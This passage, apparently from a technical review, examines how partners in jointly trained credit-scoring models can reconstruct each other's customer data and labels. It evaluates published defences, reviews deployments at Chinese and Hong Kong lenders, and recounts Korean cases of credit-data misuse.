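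The table shows the percentage of attribute values that each type of attacker recovered from the Taiwan credit data. A noise ratio of 1 was the strongest setting tested.

| Defence | AUC | Similar records and queries | Similar records only | A few real records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.784 | 98.2 | 96.0 | 93.8 | 44.3 |
| Noise in gradients, ratio 1 | 0.770 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 88.5 | 28.9 |
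| Noise in outputs, ratio 1 | 0.769 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 3.5 | 63.0 |
| Noise in outputs, ratio 0.5 | 0.775 | 98.4 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 57.5 |
| PA-iMFL | 0.767 | 98.5 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 70.7 |
| VFLDefender | 0.767 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 65.8 |

Adding noise to the gradients gave little protection because it only changes the final weights of the fintech's bottom model. The trained model still converts each record into 100 numbers in a fixed way, and the inverse network can learn to reverse that conversion whatever the weights are. VFLDefender did no better, probably because it also acts on the gradients.

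With noise in the outputs, the success rate of one attacker, the agency with a few real records, fell from 93.8 to 3.5 per cent. Random guessing recovers 13.9 per cent, so the lower figure suggests that something went wrong with the attack. In the results for a set of bank-marketing records, the figure 18.96 per cent also appears six times, for three attackers and under both kinds of noise. An inverse network that gave the same answer for every customer would produce this pattern. The networks probably failed to train, and an attacker who noticed could try again with other settings. With half as much noise, the agency with a few real records recovered 94.3 per cent.

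The loss of AUC is also hard to interpret. The model scored 0.770 with the most gradient noise and 0.765 with a thousandth as much, so variation between training runs seems to be larger than the effect of the noise. On the bank-marketing data, the defended models scored about 0.94 and the undefended one 0.825, and noise is unlikely to have improved the model that much. Yang and colleagues give the noise only as a ratio, without a privacy budget (ε), and a lender cannot calculate one from these settings.

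Hu and colleagues report a much more encouraging result for encrypted logistic regression. Each firm adds noise to its number for each customer before encrypting it. The bank's number is a − 2y, where a is its weighted sum and y is +1 for a defaulter and −1 for everyone else, so the label changes the number by 4. At ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of more than 10. A fintech that solved the equations for its batch and guessed each label from the sign of each result would be right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

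Hu and colleagues first tested this on images of the digits 0 and 1. Without noise, the sign rule recovered every label for several passes through the data. With noise, it recovered about half of them at every setting from ε = 0.1 to 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the model still classified more than 90 per cent of new images correctly. They describe the results on the Taiwan credit data as similar, but they measured accuracy and give no AUC. On that data, getting half the labels right is worse than guessing that everyone repaid, which is right for 78 per cent of customers.

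The model can tolerate so much noise because it uses only averages. Averaging over a batch of 256 customers cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 16, and the errors partly cancel over many batches. An attacker who wants one customer's label cannot average across customers to reduce the noise. Hu and colleagues prove that the additional training error from noise grows in proportion to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the effect of the noise.

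The two studies are therefore consistent. Hu and colleagues add noise several times larger than the signal to a number that the model uses only in a sum. A split network scores each customer from that customer's own embedding, so noise on that scale would ruin the score. Yang and colleagues used noise weak enough to leave the AUC almost unchanged, but noise that weak also leaves most of the record readable. An embedding of 100 numbers built from about a dozen attributes repeats information, which lets an inverse network average out part of the noise.

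Hu and colleagues' noise settings give weaker protection than an ε of 0.5 suggests, because they set δ, roughly the probability that the differential privacy guarantee fails, to 0.1. A procedure that published each person's record with 10 per cent probability could satisfy that guarantee. Analysts usually choose a δ well below one divided by the number of customers. With δ = 0.00001, their formula requires about 2.2 times as much noise.

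### Protecting the labels

If a bank adds fresh noise in every pass to the gradients it returns in a split network, the fintech can average much of the noise out. The earlier customer with a default probability of 0.2 has a gradient of −0.8 after a default and 0.2 otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a fintech that infers a default whenever the gradient is below the midpoint, −0.3, is right 69 per cent of the time. Averaging the gradients from 30 passes cuts the standard deviation to 0.18, and if the predicted probability stays near 0.2, the fintech is right 99.7 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues allow for this by increasing the noise with the number of passes.

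A bank can avoid the problem by randomising each label once, before training, and using the altered label in every pass. To satisfy ε-differential privacy for the labels, it flips each one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27 per cent at ε = 1. If 22 of 100 customers defaulted, the altered list would on average mark 37 as defaulters, of whom 16 had defaulted. Even a fintech that recovered every altered label would be right about only 43 per cent of the customers it identified as defaulters, and further training would not improve that figure. At ε = 3, the bank flips 5 per cent of the labels, and in the same example 85 per cent of the marked customers are real defaulters.

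Flipping labels makes the bank's estimates less precise. At ε = 1, the bank would need more than six times as many customers to estimate a group's 22 per cent default rate as precisely as with true labels. Flipping also shifts the predicted probabilities. A customer with a true default probability of 0.05 gets a prediction of about 0.29, because many customers who repay are labelled as defaulters. The bank can reverse this shift with the formula (p′ − q)/(1 − 2q), where p′ is the model's output and q is the flipping probability. It can also freeze the fintech's bottom model after training and refit its own top model on the true labels. The fintech receives no gradients from this refit, so it learns nothing new.

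Zhu and colleagues tested their own label defence, VFLDefender, against an attack in which a party compares the outputs of its own bottom model before and after each training step. On advertising data, an attacker with half of the attributes inferred more than 92 per cent of the labels. Encrypting the messages between the models made little difference, because each party can still see how its own model changes. VFLDefender cut the accuracy of the inferred labels from 0.86 to 0.69 and raised the error for reconstructed attributes from 0.01 to 0.14. If the attacker would score about 0.55 without the attack, as the baseline did on the advertising data, 0.69 is still a considerable advantage.

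### Shorter and altered embeddings

A fintech can also send much less information about each customer. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, in *HashVFL*, reduce the embedding to a short code of plus and minus ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Each party's bottom model computes its embedding as usual.
2. A normalisation step shifts and scales each number so that about half of the customers in a batch are positive and half are negative.
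3. The party keeps only the sign of each number and sends the signs to a neutral server, which runs the top model.
4. The server sends back gradients. The sign function has no useful gradient of its own, so each party passes the server's gradient straight through to its bottom model.

During training, the server also pushes each customer's code towards a fixed code for the customer's true class, so that all parties learn to produce similar codes.

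For a two-class task such as default, the shortest possible code is a single bit, compared with 3,200 bits for an embedding of 100 32-bit numbers. No inverse network could recover a dozen attributes from one bit, even if the attacker knew the fintech's whole bottom model, as Qiu and colleagues assume. The attacker would still learn from the bit which half of the customers the person belongs to. For 30,000 customers, the method also cuts the data the fintech sends in each pass from 12 megabytes to about 4 kilobytes.

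The reconstruction tests used only images. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the reconstructed pictures scored 0.02 to 0.09. Distance correlation, which normally rises towards 1 as two sets of data become more dependent, was 0.85 to 0.90. This high correlation does not fit Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that little information leaked.

The defence lowered accuracy from 99.0 to 97.8 per cent on handwritten digits and from 76.2 to 70.8 per cent on photographs, but raised it from 70.7 to 72.9 per cent on advertising data and from 50.3 to 69.3 per cent on data about company bankruptcies in Taiwan. The bankruptcy data are the closest to credit, but the comparison is weak. Qiu and colleagues had copied records until both outcomes were equally common, so the undefended model, at 50.3 per cent, did no better than chance. They had also limited that model to one number per party. Since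 they copied the records before separating the test set, some companies probably appear in both the training and the test data.

A model can also be accurate but give too few different scores for a lender to rank applicants. If the bank and the fintech each send one bit, the top model has only four possible inputs, so it can give thousands of applicants at most four different scores. A 16-bit code allows 65,536 combinations. The bank could also keep its own attributes at full precision and have only the fintech send a short code, but Qiu and colleagues did not design their system that way.

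Short codes do little to protect the labels either. With 16-bit codes, an attacker's accuracy in inferring labels fell from 72.3 to 69.2 per cent on the advertising data and rose from 62.4 to 63.2 per cent on the bankruptcy data. Pushing codes towards a fixed code for each class may also create a new leak. For codes longer than one bit, part of the gradient that the fintech receives points from the customer's current code towards the code of the customer's true class. The fintech could try to identify customers of the same class by looking for gradients that point towards the same code.

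The fintech can add Laplace noise to the bit and take the sign again, which flips the bit with probability ½e^(−ε/2). This would give the fintech's attributes strict differential privacy for someone the bank is scoring, but at ε = 1 the bank would receive the wrong bit 30 per cent of the time.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues, in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, try to mislead the attacker instead. They consider a network in which the fintech holds only the first layer of weights, so it sends weighted sums of its attributes. They prove that the bank cannot reconstruct attributes that could take any value, but yes-or-no attributes are an exception. For example, a fintech might hold the marital status of four customers (1, 0, 1, 0) and their scaled deposits (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). It sends twice the marriage column plus deposits (2.8,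 0.3, 2.5, 0.1), and the marriage column plus deposits (1.8, 0.3, 1.5, 0.1). The bank does not know the weights, but it can search for combinations of the two messages that contain only zeros and ones. Subtracting the second message from the first gives the marriage column (1, 0, 1, 0).

In tests on six datasets, Ye and colleagues recovered all the yes-or-no attributes in this way. Random masks did not stop the search. With their defence, the fintech simplifies its messages by reducing their mathematical rank and mixes in made-up columns of random zeros and ones, so the search finds those columns instead of the real ones. Ye and colleagues report a negligible loss of model performance.

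This defence protects yes-or-no columns such as marital status from a bank that knows nothing else about the fintech's customers. A bank that knew a few customers' true values could discard any recovered column that didn't match them. The agency with a few real records in Yang and colleagues' experiments would know such values. It could also train an inverse network directly, an attack that doesn't depend on searching for zeros and ones.

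### Changing the score

When a lender scores an applicant, the parties can give it a less exact probability. Luo and colleagues tested this by rounding the score down. In the earlier example with one unknown attribute, the bank can use a score of 0.168 to calculate the applicant's deposits of 8,000 almost exactly. With two decimals, it receives 0.16 and calculates 8,233. With one decimal, it receives 0.1 and calculates 10,389, which is above the highest possible value of 10,000.

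This agrees with Luo and colleagues' tests on two datasets, in which equation solving had a larger error than random guessing when scores were rounded to one decimal place, but was hardly affected by rounding to three. A careful bank would treat a score rounded down to 0.1 as a true probability between 0.1 and 0.2, which puts the deposits between about 7,145 and 10,000. The bank still learns that this applicant has substantial savings, but not the exact amount.

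Rounding the scores, even to one decimal, hardly affected the generator attack on logistic regression. The generator learns how the two firms' attributes relate across many customers, and that pattern remains in rounded scores. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a neural network, raised the generator's error only slightly. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the firms securely compute the correlations between their attributes before training and remove the fintech columns most closely related to the bank's. This limits what the generator can learn and may reduce accuracy only slightly, because those columns largely repeat information the bank already has. They did not measure the effect.

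Truncating default probabilities to one decimal place is too coarse for most lending. In a portfolio where nearly everyone has a default probability below 10 per cent, almost every score would become 0.0. Two decimal places can also be too few. On a loan of 10,000 that is lost entirely in a default, the expected loss is 200 at a probability of 2.0 per cent and 290 at 2.9 per cent, but both probabilities would be truncated to 0.02.

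In PRIVEE, Madabushi and colleagues multiply each class's score by a random factor. With the settings from several of their tests, a trusted coordinator draws a factor between 1 and 3.4 for the smaller probability and one between 3.4 and 5.8 for the larger. If the applicant's true default probability is 0.168 and the random factors are 2.2 and 4.6, the bank receives 0.37 for default and 3.83 for repayment. The bank knows how the method works, so it can conclude that the true default probability lies between 0.11 and 0.34. For the applicant with one unknown attribute, the deposits could therefore be between about 4,250 and 10,000.

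On census data, Madabushi and colleagues measured the error of the generator attack at half strength. The squared error rose from 0.23 without a defence to 6.55 with PRIVEE, while rounding to one decimal left it at 0.23. This 28-fold increase mostly shows that the distorted scores misled the attack. A sensible attacker who got such results would ignore the scores and guess a typical value for everyone, so the useful comparison is with that guess. The attack also treated the released scores as exact. An attacker who knew the method could divide the smaller score by 2.2, the average factor by which it was inflated, and be right on average.

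A bank can use the same correction to calibrate scores across a whole portfolio. Dividing the smaller score by 2.2 gives a result between 0.45 and 1.55 times the true probability, and the errors cancel across thousands of loans, so the bank could estimate its total expected losses reasonably well. But it could not use the corrected score to price one loan or decide whether one applicant passes a cut-off. Madabushi and colleagues leave tasks that need calibrated scores to future work.

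Repeated queries about the same person weaken this protection, and a formula by Madabushi and colleagues gives a measure of how quickly. With the settings above and a default probability of 0.168, the bank has an even chance of finding the true score to within one percentage point after 28 queries. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the coordinator could allow at most two queries. It could instead store its first answer and return it each time, at least until the applicant's data change.

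PRIVEE takes very little time to run. For 10 classes it took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 17.2 milliseconds for encryption that preserves the order of the scores and 7 minutes for a method that sorts the five highest scores under homomorphic encryption. For 10,000 classes, the times were 0.15 seconds, 7 seconds and 106 minutes. The main practical drawback is that both firms must trust the coordinator, which sees the true scores. If the assessment agency both coordinates the model and wants the fintech's data, PRIVEE gives the fintech no protection.

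### Keeping the whole calculation secret

Homomorphic encryption preserves the accuracy of a credit model but makes its messages much larger. With a 2,048-bit key, the Paillier scheme turns an 8-byte number into a 512-byte encrypted number. In SecureBoost, the bank sends two encrypted numbers per customer for each tree. For 30,000 customers and 100 trees, that is 6 million encryptions and about 3 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 48 megabytes unencrypted. If each encryption took a millisecond, the bank would need 100 minutes to encrypt the numbers on one processor core. Packing both numbers for a customer into one encrypted number halves the traffic.

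Encrypted regression also leaves each firm with a readable gradient. Secret sharing avoids this by keeping every value split between two computers, but it has other drawbacks.

Adding two shared numbers is easy, because each computer adds its own shares. To multiply them, the computers need help from random numbers that they prepared earlier. Suppose they hold shares of 40 and 3 and want the product. They also hold shares of two random numbers, 7 and 5, and of their product, 35. They reveal only the differences, 40 − 7 = 33 and 3 − 5 = −2, which look random to anyone who doesn't know 7 and 5. The product is then

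35 + 33 × 5 + (−2) × 7 + 33 × (−2) = 120

Each computer can calculate its share of this sum from the revealed differences and its own shares. The computers need fresh random numbers for each new value they multiply, and they must exchange a masked version of that value.

Secret sharing greatly increases the amount of data exchanged when the fintech's data consist mostly of zeros. Suppose an online shop has 30,000 customers and 100,000 product columns, and the average customer has bought 20 products. Only 600,000 of the 3 billion cells are nonzero. The shop can see which cells are zero, but secret shares of zero look like random numbers, so the two computers would have to mask and exchange all 3 billion cells, or 24 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

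Chen, Zhou and colleagues at Ant Group addressed this problem in *When Homomorphic Encryption Marries Secret Sharing* (2021), which describes a system for credit and fraud risk control. The two techniques can work together in this way:

1. The bank encrypts one number for each customer and sends them to the fintech.
2. The fintech multiplies them by its own attributes, skips the zeros and adds up the results.
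3. It adds a random number to each encrypted sum and sends it back.
4. The bank decrypts the masked sum and keeps it as its share. The fintech keeps the negative of the random number as its own share.

The two shares add up to the true sum, but neither firm can read it. The fintech does the multiplication on its own unencrypted data, so it needs only 600,000 products instead of 3 billion.

Secret sharing can also reduce the noise needed. Hu and colleagues have each firm add noise to every customer's number, so the sum for a batch of 256 customers contains 256 separate random errors, which together are 16 times as large as one. If the firms calculated the sum under secret sharing and added noise once, before revealing it, they could give each customer similar protection with a sixteenth of the noise. Hu and colleagues expect a combination of cryptography and differential privacy to work best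 in practice, but did not test one with secret sharing. Such a combination would protect the training data, but the bank would still receive an exact score for each new applicant unless the firms also made the score less precise.

Secure hardware can also keep the calculation secret. The firms send encrypted data to a protected area inside a processor, which decrypts them, runs the model and releases only the result. Barring side-channel attacks, the operator of the machine cannot see the data. Luo and colleagues suggest that the protected area could also run the known attacks on each score before releasing it, and withhold the score if they revealed too much about the fintech's data. They warn that this could slow scoring enormously, but give no measurements. A bank would also need a rule for applicants whose scores are withheld. These would often be the people whose data the score exposes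 most, so withholding a score would itself reveal something about the applicant.

### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. The findings could matter for a joint credit model, because Paillier encryption and the blind signatures that match customer lists both fail if someone can factor a very large number. According to a Bloomingbit report on the *Financial Times*' coverage, the findings do not break RSA-2048, which a method for factoring 2,048-bit numbers would break, so keys of that length apparently still resist factoring. This does not settle whether Paillier is safe, because its security rests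 on a stronger assumption than the difficulty of factoring.

Some newer forms of homomorphic encryption, which support both addition and multiplication, rely on problems about structured lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American post-quantum standards, but it expects the attack to improve. The assessment concerns the standards for exchanging keys and signing messages, so a lender that uses lattice-based homomorphic encryption has to ask its supplier whether the attack affects its particular scheme and key size.

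The shares in secret sharing are random numbers, so one computer can't work out a value from its share alone, whatever advances are made in mathematics. However, the two computers usually prepare their random numbers and protect their connection with ordinary encryption, which could be broken. The long-term risk is greatest for messages that a partner stores. If the encryption is broken years later, a fintech that kept the bank's encrypted training messages could decrypt them and find out who had defaulted.

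## Records of real deployments and of data misuse in joint credit scoring

Several Chinese lenders have deployed joint credit models, and firms in Hong Kong have announced similar projects. Almost everything on record about these systems comes from the companies that built or run them. These companies report accuracy gains in some detail but say much less about leakage.

### Everbright's scorecard

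The fullest account of a vertical credit model in use is *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020). Zheng, Erihe and colleagues at Everbright Technology built the model for a bank and a payment company in the same Chinese financial group. The bank had the labels and nine useful variables, and the payment company had five. The dataset had 4 million records, including 464,454 defaults.

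A scorecard is a logistic regression that divides each attribute into ranges and replaces a customer's value with the range's weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the range's share of all defaulters divided by its share of all other customers. A range that contains 20 per cent of the defaulters and 10 per cent of the others has a weight of evidence of ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. Lenders want every coefficient to be positive, because a negative one would give customers in riskier ranges a lower predicted risk. Analysts usually achieve this by dropping variables and retraining, which would take hundreds of hours under encryption. Zheng and colleagues instead reset any negative coefficient to zero after each training step. A single run took about 30 hours and kept nine variables, including three from the payment company that described household utility payments and mobile-phone costs.

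The firms trained the model with encrypted regression in WeBank's FATE software, so a coordinator held the decryption key. Zheng and colleagues do not name the coordinator, but they thank the group for running the computation on its data platform, so the key holder may have been a sister company of both firms. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the method carries no risk of disclosing data, but they did not test it against any attack. Weng and colleagues' attack on FATE shows that a bank with the key could recover hidden attributes, and here it would have had only five to recover.

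Scorecards can also leak information in a way that Zheng and colleagues do not discuss. The weight of evidence for each of the payment company's ranges depends on the bank's default labels, so if the payment company receives these values, it can work out the default rate in each range. The odds of default in the whole file were 0.131. A weight of evidence of 0.69 doubles them, which means that about 21 per cent of the customers in that range defaulted. The payment company would learn the group's default rate but not which members defaulted.

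Grouping values into ranges also makes exact scores more revealing. With continuous attributes, the bank has one equation with several unknowns and can only narrow down the customer's values. If the payment company's three variables have five ranges each, there are only 125 combinations. A bank that knows the coefficients and the weights of evidence can subtract its own part of the score and look for the combination that produces the remainder. If the score has enough decimals, often only one combination will fit, and the bank learns the customer's range on all three variables.

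### WeBank and the invoice centre

WeBank used vertical federated learning for loans to small businesses. *基于联邦学习新技术连接数据孤岛* ("Connecting data islands with new federated learning technology"), a slide deck from about 2019 by Chen Tianjian, who was deputy general manager of WeBank's AI department, describes the data each side held. The bank had about 20 variables, including a credit score from the central bank, and a record of late payment for 400,000 businesses. Its partner had about 200 variables, derived from invoices and tax data, for 60 million businesses. The two sides matched their records by taxpayer number.

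DigFin's *Tencent's WeBank applying "federated learning" in A.I* identifies WeBank's partner as a national electronic invoice centre. Chen told DigFin that the centre agreed to take part because it would remain the only owner and controller of its data. The model took up to four months to become useful, and Chen expected to update it about every six months, so slow encrypted training was not a problem.

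Neither account names a key holder. Chen told DigFin that federated learning inherently protects customers' privacy, and according to the slides, FATE solves the problem of auditing what the parties exchange. The claim about auditing is too strong. In Weng and colleagues' attack on SecureBoost, the bank hid its codes inside encrypted numbers, so an auditor reading the message log would have seen only the expected ciphertexts.

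In experiments, researchers usually divide the variables in the Taiwan credit data roughly in half, but WeBank's partner had ten times as many variables as the bank, which affects the risk. In Weng and colleagues' attack on encrypted regression, the party holding the key gets about one equation per customer from each pair of successive passes through the data. It would need at least 201 passes to recover 200 variables, compared with at least six for the five variables in Everbright's project.

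### JD Finance's random forest

JD Finance, the financial arm of a large Chinese online retailer, uses a vertical model to decide on credit applications. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *An Efficient and Robust System for Vertically Federated Random Forest* that the system has handled hundreds of millions of calls in production without a failure. A random forest averages the predictions of independently trained decision trees.

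As in SecureBoost, the lender generates the encryption keys, so the system has no separate coordinator. The lender encrypts the labels instead of gradients and sends them to its partners once, at the start. The partners return the encrypted average label for each of about 100 bins per attribute.

Yao, Wang and colleagues discuss how an honest-but-curious party could exploit the training messages. A partner could guess labels from the groups of customers that its own splits create. In response, they adopt the approach of Cheng and colleagues, in which the lender builds the first tree alone. This suits boosting, where the first tree reveals the most. In a random forest, every tree learns directly from the labels, so the second tree reveals as much as the first. A lender could also learn the order of a partner's customers by repeatedly asking about small groups. To prevent this, the system randomly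 swaps the left and right branches.

Their analysis does not cover scoring, where the design exposes more than SecureBoost does. Each exchange with the partner took 50 milliseconds, so asking one question at a time was too slow for the lender, which wanted an answer within 200 milliseconds. The partner therefore answers all of its questions about an applicant at once, including those on branches the applicant would never reach. This cut the response time to 120 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for SecureBoost. But if the forest tests deposits against 40 different thresholds, the 40 answers together place the applicant in one of 41 deposit bands.

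The need for speed also influenced the choice of encryption. Yao, Wang and colleagues replaced Paillier with a scheme that encrypts a number in 0.05 milliseconds instead of 16.6, which cut the training time on one loan dataset from 35 hours to 7. They explain how the scheme works but do not prove that it is secure. Every partner receives an encrypted label for every customer in training, so anyone who broke the scheme could see which customers had defaulted.

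### Ant Group

Chen and colleagues at Ant Group developed the system that combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, which is in use for payment fraud, not credit. Ant worked with a large merchant on 1.24 million transactions. Ant had the labels and 30,100 columns, such as the transaction amount and the user's age, and the merchant had 70,100 columns about user behaviour. Each firm has its own decryption key, and the coordinator is a program that only starts and stops the computation.

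Chen and colleagues are more critical of leakage than the other companies. They call it dangerous to deploy designs that rely on encryption alone, because these reveal the model's weights or gradients at every step. They also doubt that firms can find a third party that would never collude with either side. Both criticisms apply to the type of protocol Everbright used. According to Chen and colleagues, real projects always have two parties, because a third brings in more commercial interests and regulation. If so, the arrangement in *UIFV*, with an assessment agency between a bank and a fintech, is rarer in practice than in research.

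*Secure Collaborative Training and Inference for XGBoost* (2020) reports that Ant Financial, as Ant was then called, also used a system based on secure hardware to model loan risk in production. This is not vertical federated learning, because the data leave their owners' servers, though in encrypted form. In tests on 100,000 synthetic records from Ant, training took about five times as long as without protection. The pattern of memory access can still reveal data to the machine's operator, and hiding it made training a further 17 to 178 times slower. The risk of leakage in production therefore depends on whether a lender turns on this second protection.

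AntTech's *Privacy Computing Case Study*, which summarizes an article by Ant's own technology channel, describes a joint model by two Chinese banks, Jiangsu Bank and Ningbo Bank. The banks used Ant's secure multi-party computation platform to score loan applicants and existing borrowers. Ant claims that more than 20 financial institutions have deployed the solution.

### How much the joint models gained

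Besides AUC, lenders often report the KS statistic, which is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. It equals the share of defaulters rejected at the best cut-off minus the share of good borrowers rejected there. If the best cut-off rejects 60 per cent of defaulters, it also rejects 19 per cent of good borrowers when the KS is 0.41, and 34 per cent when the KS is 0.26.

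| Project | Purpose | Lender's data alone | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everbright | Consumer credit | AUC 0.66 to 0.69, KS 0.26 (implied by the reported gains) | AUC 0.76, KS 0.41 |
| WeBank | Small-business credit | AUC 0.64 | AUC 0.72 |
| JD Finance | Consumer credit | Not reported | AUC 0.67 and 0.66 on two files |
| Jiangsu Bank and Ningbo Bank | Small loans | Not reported | KS more than 10 per cent higher |
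| Ant and a merchant | Payment fraud | AUC 0.986, KS 0.902 | AUC 0.991, KS 0.942 |

Everbright's gain looks large for three extra variables, and Zheng and colleagues report it inconsistently. Their introduction gives an average AUC of 0.726, about 9 per cent higher than without the joint model, while their results section gives 0.76 and a gain of more than 10 per cent. They also do not report whether they tested the model on loans made after those in the training data. Chen and colleagues did test on later transactions, which is closer to real use. Ant's AUC rose by only 0.005, but with 90 per cent of alerts correct, the joint model caught 36 per cent of risky transactions instead of 26 per cent.

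JD Finance's results are evidence of speed, but not much evidence of the value of a partner's data. Yao, Wang and colleagues took both files from the company's own credit business and divided the columns among three simulated parties. They did not train a model on the lender's columns alone, so there is no way to tell how much the other columns added.

Chen Tianjian also told DigFin that the joint model had halved the number of defaults on WeBank's loans to these customers. A bank can halve defaults by approving fewer loans, so the claim means little without the approval rate. The AUC figures don't have this problem, but they all come from companies with a reason to publish successes and not failures.

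### Projects outside mainland China

Hong Kong has the clearest example of a credit bureau's involvement. TransUnion, an international bureau, launched a network there with the technology firm Openhive, whose platform connects companies that want data with companies that have them. TransUnion contributes credit data and analytical expertise, and describes the network as the first of its kind in the city. It calls the service "privacy-preserved", but that label does not show whether the bureau, Openhive or the lender holds the keys and labels.

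*ASTRI applies privacy-preserving 'Federated Learning' technology for credit scoring of MSMEs*, a press release on Finextra, describes a project from about 2021. ASTRI, a Hong Kong research institute, brought together Standard Chartered, Ping An OneConnect Bank, a restaurant-review site and a freight platform to assess small businesses. Ping An called it a one-year pilot. The release gives no accuracy figures.

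The partners promised that during training nobody would see consumers' personal data or learn which businesses were in the data. A bank would get a data provider's assessment of a business only after the business had applied for a loan and given permission. This design appears to send the bank a summary for each applicant, which limits what the bank can reconstruct about the applicant's customers or sales.

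A data owner can also sell a finished credit score without joint training. ITU's *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* describes how a phone company can turn its subscribers' data into a credit score for lenders, and gives the South Korean operator KT as an example. The lender receives one number per person and no training messages. But the operator has no default labels from that lender, so its score may fit the lender's borrowers less well.

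Other projects use related technology for different purposes. In Canada, Scotiabank has led an effort among banks to detect money laundering with the same secure-hardware system that Ant used. In mainland China, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank's public filing *金融科技创新应用声明书* ("Statement on an innovative fintech application", 2023) describes a model that combines the bank's data with a phone operator's to detect fraudulent transfers. The bank planned to start the service in September 2023. It commits to obtaining customers' explicit permission and to encrypting the intermediate values with secure multi-party computation. These commitments are more specific than the assurances of Everbright or WeBank, but they are plans, not test results.

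### How rare real use is

The survey *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that organisations have deployed very few vertical systems. One of the team works at WeBank, which has an interest in the technology's success. The conclusion rests on two earlier surveys rather than a count of companies, so it could miss systems that nobody has written about. The finding is still hard to reconcile with Ant's claim of more than 20 institutions, unless most of them use other forms of secure computation or count trials as deployments.

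Wu and colleagues also tried to measure how often real data suit the method. They sampled 1,000 databases from a collection built from Wikidata, the open database behind Wikipedia, and treated each as a separate company. Of the database pairs that could be linked, only 0.2 per cent matched completely, 3.5 per cent matched in part and 70.9 per cent shared columns but no identical records. The remaining 25.4 per cent had no columns in common.

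The 0.2 per cent figure is weak evidence about lending, because the Wikidata tables average 118 rows and cover subjects such as sport and clinical trials, whereas a bank and a fintech can match people by phone or identity number. Limited overlap is a more relevant problem for lenders, since most methods assume that both firms have the same customers. WeBank's 400,000 businesses make up at most 0.7 per cent of the invoice centre's 60 million.

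### The gap between attack research and practice

Attacks in published experiments may also be less effective in real projects. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines this for backdoor attacks, in which a passive party trains the model to respond to a hidden signal. A dishonest fintech could later add the signal to an applicant's embedding so that the bank approves the loan. The attack manipulates scores and does not expose customer data, but the attacker usually starts by inferring labels, so some of the findings also apply to leakage.

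Zhao and colleagues ran nine published attacks under identical conditions. Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80 per cent on a standard set of photographs, but in the common test three of the nine stayed below 30 per cent. Results also varied widely between datasets. One attack, for example, succeeded 93 per cent of the time on vehicle data and 7 per cent on human movement data. Zhao and colleagues also found that gradients reveal labels only early in training, and that embeddings become informative only after the bottom model has learned something.

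Their main objection is that all nine attacks assume the passive party knows something about the task, such as one customer's label or the number of outcomes. They conclude that none of the attacks is feasible without this information, which the active party has no duty to disclose.

This objection is much weaker in credit scoring. A fintech that joins a lending project usually knows that the model predicts default and that default is the rarer of two outcomes. The invoice centre in WeBank's project knew that the model was for credit risk. A fintech that also lends can guess some of the labels from its own defaulters. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, six of the nine attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on the only dataset with two outcomes. None of their data concern loans, so a lender cannot take a success rate from the study, but it also should not assume that its partner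 knows too little to attack.

### Why the absence of reported leaks is weak evidence

None of these accounts of deployed systems mentions a leak of customer data through the model, but this is not very reassuring because such a leak would probably go unnoticed and unreported. An honest-but-curious party can train an inverse network on its own computers months after receiving the embeddings, leaving no trace in its partner's logs.

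Ordinary data thefts often come to light when the stolen records turn up for sale or investigators find a copy. Reconstructed data are harder to trace. If a bank estimates an applicant's deposits and uses the estimate to set the interest rate, the applicant sees only the rate. An employee might report the practice, or a regulator might find the attack code during an inspection, but neither is likely in any particular year.

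The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no partner has tried to reconstruct data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 joint models are in use, one partner in five has tried to reconstruct data, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of becoming public. The expected number of public reports is 50 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.1, so there is about a 90 per cent chance of no reports at all, compared with 100 per cent if nobody had tried. Any low chance of detection gives a similar result. A test on the actual model would be far more informative than years without a reported incident.

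### Two Korean cases of misuse

Customer data have leaked from credit scoring and related services that did not use federated learning. In January 2014, South Korean prosecutors announced that an employee of Korea Credit Bureau, a credit-rating firm, had stolen customer data from KB Kookmin Card, Lotte Card and NH NongHyup Card. The employee copied the files to a portable drive while working on the companies' fraud-detection systems, and sold data to marketing firms. The stolen data covered about 20 million people and included names, identity numbers and card details. Regulators barred the three card companies from taking on new customers for three months.

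Vertical federated learning would probably not have prevented this theft. The employee took the files from inside the card companies, and federated learning would have left the raw files there. Engineers would still have needed access to clean the data and build the attributes. Encrypted storage, a block on portable drives and artificial test data would have been more useful. Federated learning would have helped only if it had let the bureau do its work without sending anyone into the companies' systems. The case also weakens the assumption that a credit bureau is a safe key holder because it is regulated, since one employee with access was able to steal the data.

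The second case is closer to a joint credit model. Kakao Pay, a large South Korean payment app, sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay, Ant Group's payment service. Alipay used the data to build a score for Apple that estimated how likely a customer was to have too little money to pay. Apple wanted the score because it combines several small purchases into one charge. Kakao Pay sent data on all of its users, including those who had never paid Apple through the app.

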